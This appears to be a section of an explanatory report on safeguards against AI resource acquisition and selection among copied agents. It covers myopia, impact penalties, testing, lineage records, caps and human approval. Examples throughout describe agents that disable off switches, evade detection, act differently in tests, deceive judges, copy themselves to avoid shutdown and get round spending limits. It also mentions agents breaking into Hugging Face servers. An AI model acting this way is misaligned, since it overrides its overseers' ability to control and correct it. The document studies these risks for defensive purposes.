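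Some researchers have proposed designing agents to be unaware of human oversight, so that they have no reason to act against it. This prevents agents from planning to evade oversight, but selection can still favor those that happen to evade it. In the earlier example, an operator deleted assistants caught taking extra computing power, and the ones that were hard to detect eventually replaced the others. This could have happened even if none of the assistants knew that the operator was checking.

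### Myopia

A myopic agent gives no weight to later consequences, so it has no reason to gather resources for later use. In the example with a hub and four outcomes, an agent that looked only one step ahead always accepted shutdown. In reinforcement learning, developers can specify a myopic objective by setting the discount rate γ to zero, so that only the present reward counts.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an agent meant to care only about its current reward behaves that way. The agent played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in the current round by refusing to cooperate. Its opponent was its own past self, so cooperating was an investment that lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. An agent that cares only about the present should never cooperate, so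 one that cooperates fails the test.

Ordinary learning algorithms mostly passed the test, although one standard method, Q-learning, sometimes failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Learners then often failed the test, although their rewards were unchanged and still counted only the present.

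Comparing learners over many rounds can favor long-term investment even if no learner looks beyond the current round. Suppose investing lowers a learner's reward by 1 unit in the current round and raises it by 3 units in the next. A myopic learner considers only the current round, so it has no reason to invest. But over ten rounds, a learner that always invests, perhaps by accident, earns −1 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 17, while one that never invests earns 0. A trainer who compares totals after ten rounds will copy the learner that invested.

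Krueger and colleagues found the same thing in a prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. If it guessed above 0.5 for one number, its expected squared error on that number rose by at least 0.25, but the other number stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. They also simulated a news service, where article recommenders trained with the copying step changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than those trained without it.

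An operator who compares assistants by monthly revenue and copies the highest earners adds the same kind of outer loop. An assistant that considers only its current answer may still happen to suggest a further task. If the customer pays for that task a week later, the operator becomes more likely to copy that assistant. These experiments are the most direct evidence that copying can undo a safeguard inside each system. They used small learners in environments that deliberately rewarded the unwanted behaviour, so they show that it can happen but not how often it happens in practice.

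Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it rarely benefits from its own investments. Learners then passed both simple tests, but the remedy did not work well in the simulated news service. An operator could try something similar by rotating assistants among customers, so that the assistant that made a suggestion would often not be the one that earned from it. This would not help if customers paid during the same conversation.

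### Impact penalties

Another approach lets an agent plan ahead but charges it for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's utility as

U = u − μR

where u is the value of its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that an agent can't justify a huge impact by doing slightly better at its task. To measure R, they compare the expected future with the agent switched on and with it never successfully switched on. They suggest tracking millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent that gained great power would find it hard to leave them all roughly as they would otherwise have been.

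A penalty of this kind needs a workable definition of impact, and *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that even defining low impact raises many theoretical and practical problems. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers a definition called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, known as auxiliary goals. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

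R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i by taking action a and then pursuing that goal as well as it could. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by Scale removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

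Suppose the route planner has two auxiliary goals, studying proteins and translating documents. If it does nothing, it could score 40 on the first and 60 on the second, so Scale is 100. Renting a hundred times as much computing power would raise each score by 30, so the penalty is 60. With λ at 0.67, Turner's default, renting the servers reduces the planner's reward by 0.40. If better routes add only 0.30, the planner won't rent the servers. With λ at 0.4, the reduction is 0.24, so the planner rents them.

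Turner tested attainable utility preservation in five small grid worlds, including one where the agent could disable its own off switch on the way to its goal. An ordinary learner caused the unwanted side effect in three of the five. The full version of the method gave the best outcome in all five, including leaving the switch alone. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

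Small changes to the design made the method fail. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled its off-switch, because an agent that stays on can achieve more than one that has shut down. The off-switch test also needed a penalty calculated over several future steps, because shutdown came two steps after the agent's chance to act. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left it unable to do anything else.

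The penalty applies only to changes that an agent's own action makes, so it misses much of what happens under selection. When an assistant suggests a paid task, its ability to study proteins or translate documents hardly changes. A month later, the operator gives more computing power to assistants of its type. The operator would have done so whatever the assistant did at that moment, so the extra computing power is treated as part of doing nothing, and the assistant loses no reward. Turner compared each action with doing nothing at that step because an agent compared with a world in which it had never acted might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then throw the vase away to bring the world back to what it would have been.

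Limiting each agent's resources also does not limit how many agents there are. Suppose no agent may control more than 0.01% of a country's computing power. This would stop any single agent from taking over a large data centre, but 6,000 agents at the limit would control 60%. If operators start with 100 such agents, which together hold 1%, and increase their number by 10% a month, they will have 6,000 after 43 months, without any agent exceeding its limit.

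Measuring an agent's impact by comparison with a world without it has a similar weakness. If one of the 6,000 agents had never run, another would probably have served its customers, so each agent's measured impact could be close to zero, even though the country would look very different if none of them had run. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that each have a low impact but together have a large one, in their section on getting useful work from low-impact systems.

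### Testing before release

Testers can look for agents that hoard resources or resist shutdown, and developers can retrain or withhold the ones that do. These tests can catch an agent that decides through its own reasoning to acquire resources, if it reasons the same way in testing as in use. When selection among competing agents causes the acquisition, every agent can pass the tests while the population grows less safe.

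Suppose developers release two types of assistant. Careful ones exceed their computing budget in 0.1% of tasks and careless ones in 2%. The limit for release is 2.5%, so both types pass. At first, 10% of assistants are careless, and the population as a whole exceeds its budget in 0.29% of tasks. The number of careless assistants then grows by 10% a round and the number of careful ones by 5%. After 65 rounds, about 70% of assistants are careless. Even if developers have meanwhile made each type safer by cutting its failure rate by a tenth, the population exceeds its budget in about 1.3% of tasks, more than four times as often as at first.

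Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that competition favors agents that spend less effort on safety, even if no agent reduces its own effort, and that tests on isolated agents can't detect this. They call the effect "Simpson's paradox of safety", after the statistical effect in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their argument is theoretical, and their experiments compared two agent frameworks without following a population of competing agents.

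Individual agents can also change after release. Lin and colleagues point out that a safety certificate applies only to the version that the testers saw, while an agent that redesigns itself in use may soon differ from that version. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how harmless information becomes unsafe through reuse. For example, an assistant might note that one customer let it run a second server overnight, then turn the note into a standing procedure and start running second servers for everyone. Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers but found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from the original fault, or whether the fault returns once the agent resumes updating itself.

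Small changes that would each pass a test can also add up. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how well the model could answer factual questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step. Every article went through every rewrite, so there was no selection, and all of the change was transmission in the terms of the Price equation.

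Agents that are safe alone may also be unsafe together, even if the mix of agents stays the same. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would not spread misinformation on their own but create a cascade of it when they interact. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a list of dangerous ones. It proves that safe agents can form an unsafe system by constructing pairs of agents that are safe on every input when run alone but unsafe together. One could imagine an agent that requests a dangerous program only after it receives a particular password, and another that only sends that password.

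*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole system in a controlled environment over many rounds, since such failures need time to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test how agents behave together even after each has passed its own evaluation. Such testing can be expensive. In *Pandora's Toolbox*, the upper limit on the number of steps a tester would have to check grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the limit is 1,000 steps for one agent, it is a million for two and a thousand trillion for five. Hammond and colleagues point out that competing developers may also be reluctant to share their agents for joint tests.

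A test of the whole system can find failures that come from interaction, but it covers only the mix of agents present during the test. In the example with two types of assistant, a full test at the start would have correctly measured the initial failure rate of 0.29%, but testers would have to repeat the test as the mix changed.

### When every system has the safeguard

Selection needs variation, so if no system takes resources beyond its budget, and copies never lose this restraint, selection cannot favour systems that do. In the Price equation, the covariance between that trait and growth is then zero.

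How much protection an incomplete safeguard gives depends on how many systems lack it and how much it slows growth. Let p be the share of resources held by systems without the safeguard, and let c be the fraction by which the safeguard reduces a system's growth factor. The share formula from the earlier models then becomes

p′ = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

Let p be the share of resources held by systems without the safeguard, and let c be the fraction by which the safeguard reduces a system's growth factor each round. If p is zero, it stays at zero for any c. If c is zero, p does not change. Otherwise, the ratio of unprotected to protected resources is multiplied by 1/(1 − c) each round.

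| Share without the safeguard at the start | Rounds to reach half if the safeguard costs 1% | Rounds to reach half if it costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.01% | 917 | 180 |
| 1% | 458 | 90 |
| 10% | 219 | 43 |

Reducing the initial unprotected share of resources from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the time that unprotected systems need to reach half of all resources. Reducing the safeguard's cost from 5% to 1% makes that time about five times as long. Developers who can't reach every system may therefore gain more by reducing a safeguard's cost than by persuading a few more firms to adopt it. With monthly rounds and 1% of resources unprotected at the start, unprotected systems would stay below half for 38 years if the safeguard costs 1%, and for seven and a half years if it costs 5%. These figures assume that nobody removes unprotected systems or adds the safeguard to them.

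Some safeguards may have little effect on how well a system does its task. Turner reports that attainable utility preservation worked in complex environments based on the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that live and die by simple rules. It added little overhead and did not reduce performance on the intended task. But when a safeguard succeeds in limiting resource acquisition, it can slow a system's growth even if it barely affects performance. For example, a route planner that refuses to rent extra servers may produce plans nearly as good as those of a rival that rents them, yet control far less computing power.

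A safeguard can also make systems grow faster if customers prefer agents that stay within their budgets. The cost c is then negative, and systems without the safeguard lose share even if they start with most of the resources. Boudry expects the market to reward obedience in this way. The market is more likely to reward restraint in gathering resources where the customer pays for the extra computing power than where the customer benefits from it.

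The safeguard must also survive copying. Suppose every system has it at the start, but 0.1% of protected copies lose it each round, perhaps because someone retrains them for a new purpose. If the safeguard reduces a system's resources by 5% each round, unprotected systems hold half of all resources after 77 rounds, compared with 693 rounds if it has no effect on resources.

Many agents run on a small number of base models, which makes a shared safeguard easier to achieve. If a developer builds restraint into one of these models, every agent that uses the model unchanged has it too, and this can protect the population from selection. Hammond and colleagues see a danger in this concentration, because a flaw in the model also reaches all of its agents at once. The safeguard can therefore fail in every agent at the same time.

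The donor game, in which every agent in a population ran on the same model, offers some evidence that a shared disposition can persist under selection. Hammond and colleagues describe cooperation among its Claude agents as consistently high, but average resources rose in only some of the original Claude runs. A shared model does not guarantee cooperation, because agents running on it can still adopt different strategies.

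A universal safeguard also removes variation only in the trait it covers. If every assistant is corrigible, selection can't replace corrigible assistants with defiant ones, but it can still favour the ones that suggest further paid tasks. If developers ban those suggestions everywhere, the assistants that earn most for some other reason, such as longer conversations, will gain share instead. The measures act on the two mechanisms as follows:

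| Measure | Against an agent that reasons its way to resources | When selection is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned goals | The agent gathers only what its principal would want | Resources move to the owners who expand fastest, and their agents help them |
| Corrigibility | People can stop the agent and take resources back, but it may gather them until told to stop | No effect until an operator gives the order, though the option remains |
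| Myopia | The agent has no reason to gather resources for later | Copying favours habits that pay off later, even in agents that don't plan |
| Impact penalty | Large gains cost the agent more than they are worth, if developers set the penalty well | Each agent stays within its limit while the number of agents grows |
| Testing before release | Developers can catch the agent, unless it behaves differently in tests | Every type can pass while the less safe types gain share |
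| One of these safeguards in every system and every copy | As effective as the safeguard itself | Selection can't remove the safeguard, but can still favour traits it doesn't cover |

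## Safety measures that act on copying, resources and selection

Even when every assistant in a population has the same safeguard, the ones that earn the most can still multiply, because the operator copies them. Other measures govern the operator's choices, including who may copy a system, what its copies inherit, how many resources the copies may hold and how people decide which ones to keep. The general reason for such measures, given in *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), is that agents can each pass every safety check and still produce a population that breaks a collective limit.

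### Permission to copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, controlling replication would require a person to approve any step by which a system deploys itself or installs itself on a machine. The three researchers also propose licences, staged releases and audits, among other measures.

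Approval matters most where systems could spread by themselves. In the earlier example, each copy of a self-copying system left 1.2 successors on average. If the owners of computers blocked a quarter of those copies, the average would fall to 0.9 and the lineage would die out. An imperfect control can therefore stop a lineage whose members are all alike. But if owners blocked only 10% of the copies of one variant, it would average 1.08 successors per copy and keep growing while the others disappeared.

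Requiring human approval for new copies does much less inside a company, because the person approving them may still go by revenue. A manager who approves more copies of whichever assistants earn the most gets the same result as a program that copies them automatically.

Approval also takes time. If a coding agent divides a job among 50 temporary helpers and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, the job waits 100 minutes. Most operators would approve a quota in advance, which takes almost no time, but then nobody checks which kinds of agent fill it. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between a system's usefulness and people's control over it, and they think this trade-off makes even human-controlled breeding riskier.

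### Records of what copies inherit

Treating variants as genetic material means tracking and reviewing the model and anything else that passes a trait from one system to the next. For example, developers can attach an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour, to many copies of a model or merge it into new models.

Suppose 40 firms attach the same free adapter to their assistants because it helps the assistants finish more tasks, but it also makes them request wider access. An investigator who has records of only the base models will see no link between the 40 assistants. If the firms also record the adapter, the investigator can trace the requests to that one file, and all 40 firms can remove it.

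Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep such lineage records for system prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. They assess whether a system can evolve by examining five properties. The table shows how these apply to the operator with 1,000 assistants.

| Property to assess | The operator's 1,000 assistants |
|---|---|
| The system replicates or creates new instances autonomously | Yes, if a program carries out the monthly division |
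| Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in later versions | Yes, copies keep the instructions |
| Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, new tools or self-modification produce variation | Only the quirk that 100 of them started with |
| Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion exert selection pressure | Yes, through revenue |
| The system can act through browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's workflows | No, it only talks to customers |

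Rana and Singh don't say how many of the properties make a system evolvable, or how much of each is too much, so an assessor would have to decide whether the assistants count as evolvable. The assistants would probably deserve attention because revenue selects among their heritable instructions, even though they have no special access to anything.

Rana and Singh also want developers to meet explicit conditions before releasing agents. Agents must not acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant must carry a revocable digital signature. Agents must run in isolated environments, with independent logs of their riskier actions, and must pass shutdown tests in settings that differ from training.

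The route planner that rents servers on the company's account would fail the condition on cloud computing. The 1,000 assistants could meet every condition, because the operator gives them their computing power. The release conditions therefore deal mainly with agents that take resources, while the assessment of the five properties could also identify populations that get their resources from people.

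Lineage records make revocation more useful because, when a flaw turns up in a model, its developer needs to know which descendants have it. For the IBM model on Hugging Face, a complete revocation would have to reach 146 models. The records would also help to determine how a behavior spread, which market figures alone can't show.

These measures depend on complete and honest records, and voluntary records tend to deteriorate. On Hugging Face, the length of documentation halved on average with each descendant. At that rate, only 3% of the original length would remain after five generations. Recording everything is also a lot of work. If each of the 1,000 assistants updated its memory after every one of 50 daily conversations, the operator would have 50,000 new entries a day. Leaving out memories would greatly reduce the work, but it would miss agents that change while running, such as Continual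 Harness, which Rana and Singh cite. It can revise its own prompt, helper agents, skills and memory during a single run.

### Caps and taxes on resources

A cap or tax on resources limits what copies can gain without restricting copying. Its effect depends on whose resources are counted together. A limit on each agent, as in the example of the 6,000 agents, doesn't limit the number of agents. A limit on each lineage works better because it stops any one lineage from taking over. But if ten unrelated lineages have the same resource-gathering habit, each can grow to a 10% limit, and together they will hold all the resources. Developers could also avoid the limit by splitting one lineage into several, unless lineage records show the common ancestor.

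The most obvious tax, a flat percentage of every agent's resources, has no effect on selection. Suppose the government takes 5% each round and spends it elsewhere. In the share calculation, this multiplies both the carriers' growth factor of 1.10 and everyone else's 1.05 by 0.95. The ratio between them stays the same, so the carriers still reach half of all resources after 99 rounds, though the agents have fewer resources in total than they would without the tax.

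A tax on gains slows selection. If the government takes half of what each agent gains, the carriers grow by 5% and the others by 2.5%, and the carriers need 191 rounds to reach half. Sharing the proceeds equally among agents, as in the earlier levy example, slows selection more, but only if the number of carriers doesn't grow. If every new copy received a share, operators would have a reason to make more copies.

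In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris recommends a related limit, on how much computing power people give to each program's descendants, because it makes the outcome of selection more predictable. This limits how fast a line of programs can grow, but not how much computing power it can eventually hold. If the computing power of the most successful programs grows by 10% a generation, it will still be a thousand times larger after 73 generations.

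Charging agents for resources can reduce how much they use. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for tokens, agents came to use about half as many but also became less accurate, because nobody rewarded accuracy. An operator who charges assistants for computing power would also need to reward good work.

These measures depend on someone being able to find out who controls what. That is fairly easy for an assistant that runs on its operator's servers, but much harder for an agent that has a bank account, hires contractors and buys services from other agents. Caps also reduce the benefit to the public whenever a capped system is the best one available.

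### Objective tests instead of human judges

Harris's other recommendation is meant to stop selection from favouring programs that fool human evaluators. He provisionally suggests that people choose which programs reproduce based on how well the programs perform a well-defined computational task.

Giving human judges control of less computing power slows the spread of deceptive programs but does not stop it. Suppose an honest type and a deceptive type of program are equally capable and would both grow by a factor of 1.05 per round, but fooling the judges raises the deceptive type's growth factor to 1.10. Starting from 1% of the population, the deceptive type reaches half after 99 rounds. If judges control only a fifth as much of the computing power, deception raises the growth factor only to 1.06, and the deceptive type still reaches half after 485 rounds.

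Müller and colleagues would keep human judges but use routine testing to put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. To cancel the five-point advantage in the example, testers would have to catch and retire more than 4.5% of the deceptive copies every round, even as the easily detected ones disappeared.

An objective test may still be open to manipulation, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped that their test was. A test also covers only what its designers can measure, and much of what people want from an assistant, such as advice that serves the customer's interests, is hard to measure without asking for a person's opinion.

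Ranking assistants by revenue is objective, because the operator doesn't need to trust anyone's impression of them, but it also spreads the habit of suggesting further paid tasks. Objective criteria remove one advantage of deception, but only if deceiving customers doesn't raise the score. They limit resource acquisition only if the score leaves resources out or subtracts them.

### What people reward, and how often

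People could also change which behaviour they reward. *Alignment by Socialization*, by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, uses a lineage model to examine the effects of inconsistent rewards. All copies again face the same choice, here between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only those that take the rewarded action reproduce.

Suppose the choice is between taking extra computing power to finish a task and staying within budget. People reward taking extra in a fraction q of generations, and a fraction p of the lineage's copies take extra. The lineage grows fastest if p equals q. Any other division lowers its logarithmic growth rate per generation by

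q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If an operator overlooks budget overruns in one month out of ten, because a deadline is near and the extra work brings in money, q is 10%. With one generation a month, the lineage then loses the following amounts of growth:

| Share of copies that take extra computing power | Growth lost per generation |
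|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 10% | None |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 0% | The lineage dies out in the first month that rewards taking extra |

Rewarding overruns only occasionally is therefore enough to keep them in the population. A lineage that almost always stays within budget does worse than one that exceeds it a tenth of the time. If people never reward overruns, the best share of copies that exceed the budget is zero, but selection removes such copies slowly when they are rare. A lineage in which 1% of copies exceed the budget grows only 1% more slowly than one in which none do, so its size relative to the other takes about 69 generations to halve.

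The exact match between p and q depends on strong assumptions. All copies must face the same rewarded action, and those that choose wrongly must leave no offspring. If an operator only gave those copies less computing power, the division would be different.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao also compare ways of building the choice between a task and a rule into an agent. One is to give each a fixed weight, but then a large enough task reward outweighs the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. Another, which they call socialization, is to let the agent learn from how often people reward each action. With enough experience, the agent makes the same trade-offs as those people.

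Later training can undo what an agent learned. Suppose an agent's chance of breaking the rule equals the share of past cases in which people rewarded breaking it, and it starts as if it had seen one case of each kind. After 98 cases in which people reward keeping the rule, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. If a developer then trains it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, ten cases raise the rate to 10%, and 98 raise it to 50%. With 998 cases of good training, it takes 110 cases to reach 10% and 998 to reach 50%. An agent that remembers only its latest 50 cases will break the rule half the time after 25 cases in the test environment, however much good training it had earlier.

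The alternative is a hard prohibition, which later experience can't change. It suits cases where a single violation would end a deployment, but a mistaken prohibition stays in place and may do harm. For example, an absolute ban on renting servers would have stopped the route planner from getting more computing power during an emergency, when the company would have wanted it to do so.

Experiments with small neural networks in the same paper suggest that the training target and the agent's memory affect the outcome of such learning, but they don't show that deployed language models learn this way. The approach also depends on the people giving the rewards, since an agent in an environment that rewards bad conduct will learn it just as effectively.

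### Developers and models outside the rules

Most of these measures fail if enough developers ignore them. They are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A developer can revoke a model's signature, but someone who has the files can still run them on a private computer that doesn't check signatures, or remove a prohibition by training the model further.

Companies that rent out computing power could enforce some rules even then. If the firms that own 90% of the available computing power refuse to run unsigned systems, those systems can use at most 10%, whatever their growth advantage. But firms that don't check signatures would attract the customers the others turn away. If their computing power grew by 10% a year and the other firms' by 5%, they would own half of the total after 47 years.

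Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' measures against self-replicating AI and would probably ban such agents outright, even though he expects someone to release one eventually. A ban would still reduce the number of releases, which would give selection fewer variants to act on.

*Instrumental succession* argues more generally that companies and states are already passing their own instrumental dispositions on to AI systems, so rules that cover only the systems will miss the most important early stages. This argument supports rules on operators, who decide how to divide computing power. But the article also recommends letting AI systems improve themselves with people involved, and warns against unnecessary technical blocks on AI capabilities or on communication between AIs. Whether a limit on replication is unnecessary depends on how soon copying could escape human control, which Boudry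 and Müller and colleagues dispute.

### Whether anyone can stop the competition

Rules on copying and resources last only if competition doesn't erode them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks when people can prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers' populations grew and they tended to win conflicts over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, and most people would probably not have chosen the change, but hunter-gatherers had to take up farming, move or die.

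Assadi identifies three conditions that could, in principle, stop competitive pressure. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage. Strong coordination among many states could do the same without a single authority. And if defence became much easier than attack, each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. A country that could defend itself this easily could keep its AI systems restrained even if its rivals didn't restrain theirs.

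If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose someone puts the chance of no world government at 80%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 70%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are absent at 60%. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least about 34%. Assadi doesn't defend particular figures, but argues that a person would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will come about to dismiss the possibility.

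He also gives evidence on the other side. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though he thinks nuclear is generally safer and would make them more competitive. So societies can keep a rule for a long time even when it makes them less competitive. He suspects this may not last, because it depends partly on technology changing too quickly for any one practice to win out. If technological change slowed, selection would have time to act. But operators who reallocate computing power every day could put AI systems through many rounds of selection before the technology changes, so rapid change offers less protection against selection among them.

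AI might also help people choose their future. Assadi suggests that very capable AI systems could enforce rules without ageing or dying, and that if a system's goals drifted, people could reset it to an earlier state. A reset would require a record of that state, which lineage records would supply, and someone with the authority to order it. Assadi adds that attempts to stop competition may fail or create serious risks, and he leaves open how bad a future that nobody chose would be.

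Limiting AI copying is a smaller task than ending competition altogether. A group of countries might agree on limits while still competing in everything else, as long as they can check each other's compliance and the limits remain a small burden.

### The same measures against one capable agent

A single agent can reason that it should acquire resources, without any copying or selection over generations. Changing the criteria for copying won't stop such an agent once it is running. It may do well on an objective test because it understands that a good score will get it more computing power. Socialization could make such an agent less likely to arise, but one that already has another goal might behave well for as long as it expects rewards for doing so. Lineage records wouldn't stop it on its first day of use, but they would help investigators find related systems afterwards.

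Limits enforced from outside the agent work better. If the cloud provider won't rent more than ten servers to the company without a manager's approval, the route planner can't get a hundred, whatever its reason for requesting them. Requiring approval for new copies would stop an agent from setting up a backup of itself to avoid shutdown, and revocable signatures would let people switch off the original and any copies together.

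The measures that work against both mechanisms are therefore limits on the combined resources of an owner's agents, human approval for exceeding those limits, and control over who may run new copies. They are much stronger together than separately. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 assistants has a fixed limit on computing power. Neither an assistant's requests nor selection can then raise total use above that limit. But assistants that suggest further paid tasks will still take a growing share of the computing power. To prevent this, the operator would have to stop allocating computing power according to revenue.

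Unlike an assistant acting on habit, a capable agent can also look for ways around an outside limit. The agent might persuade a manager to approve more servers, use a supplier that doesn't check, or break into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A spending limit that holds for years against 1,000 assistants acting on habit could fail within hours against one agent that understands how the provider enforces it.
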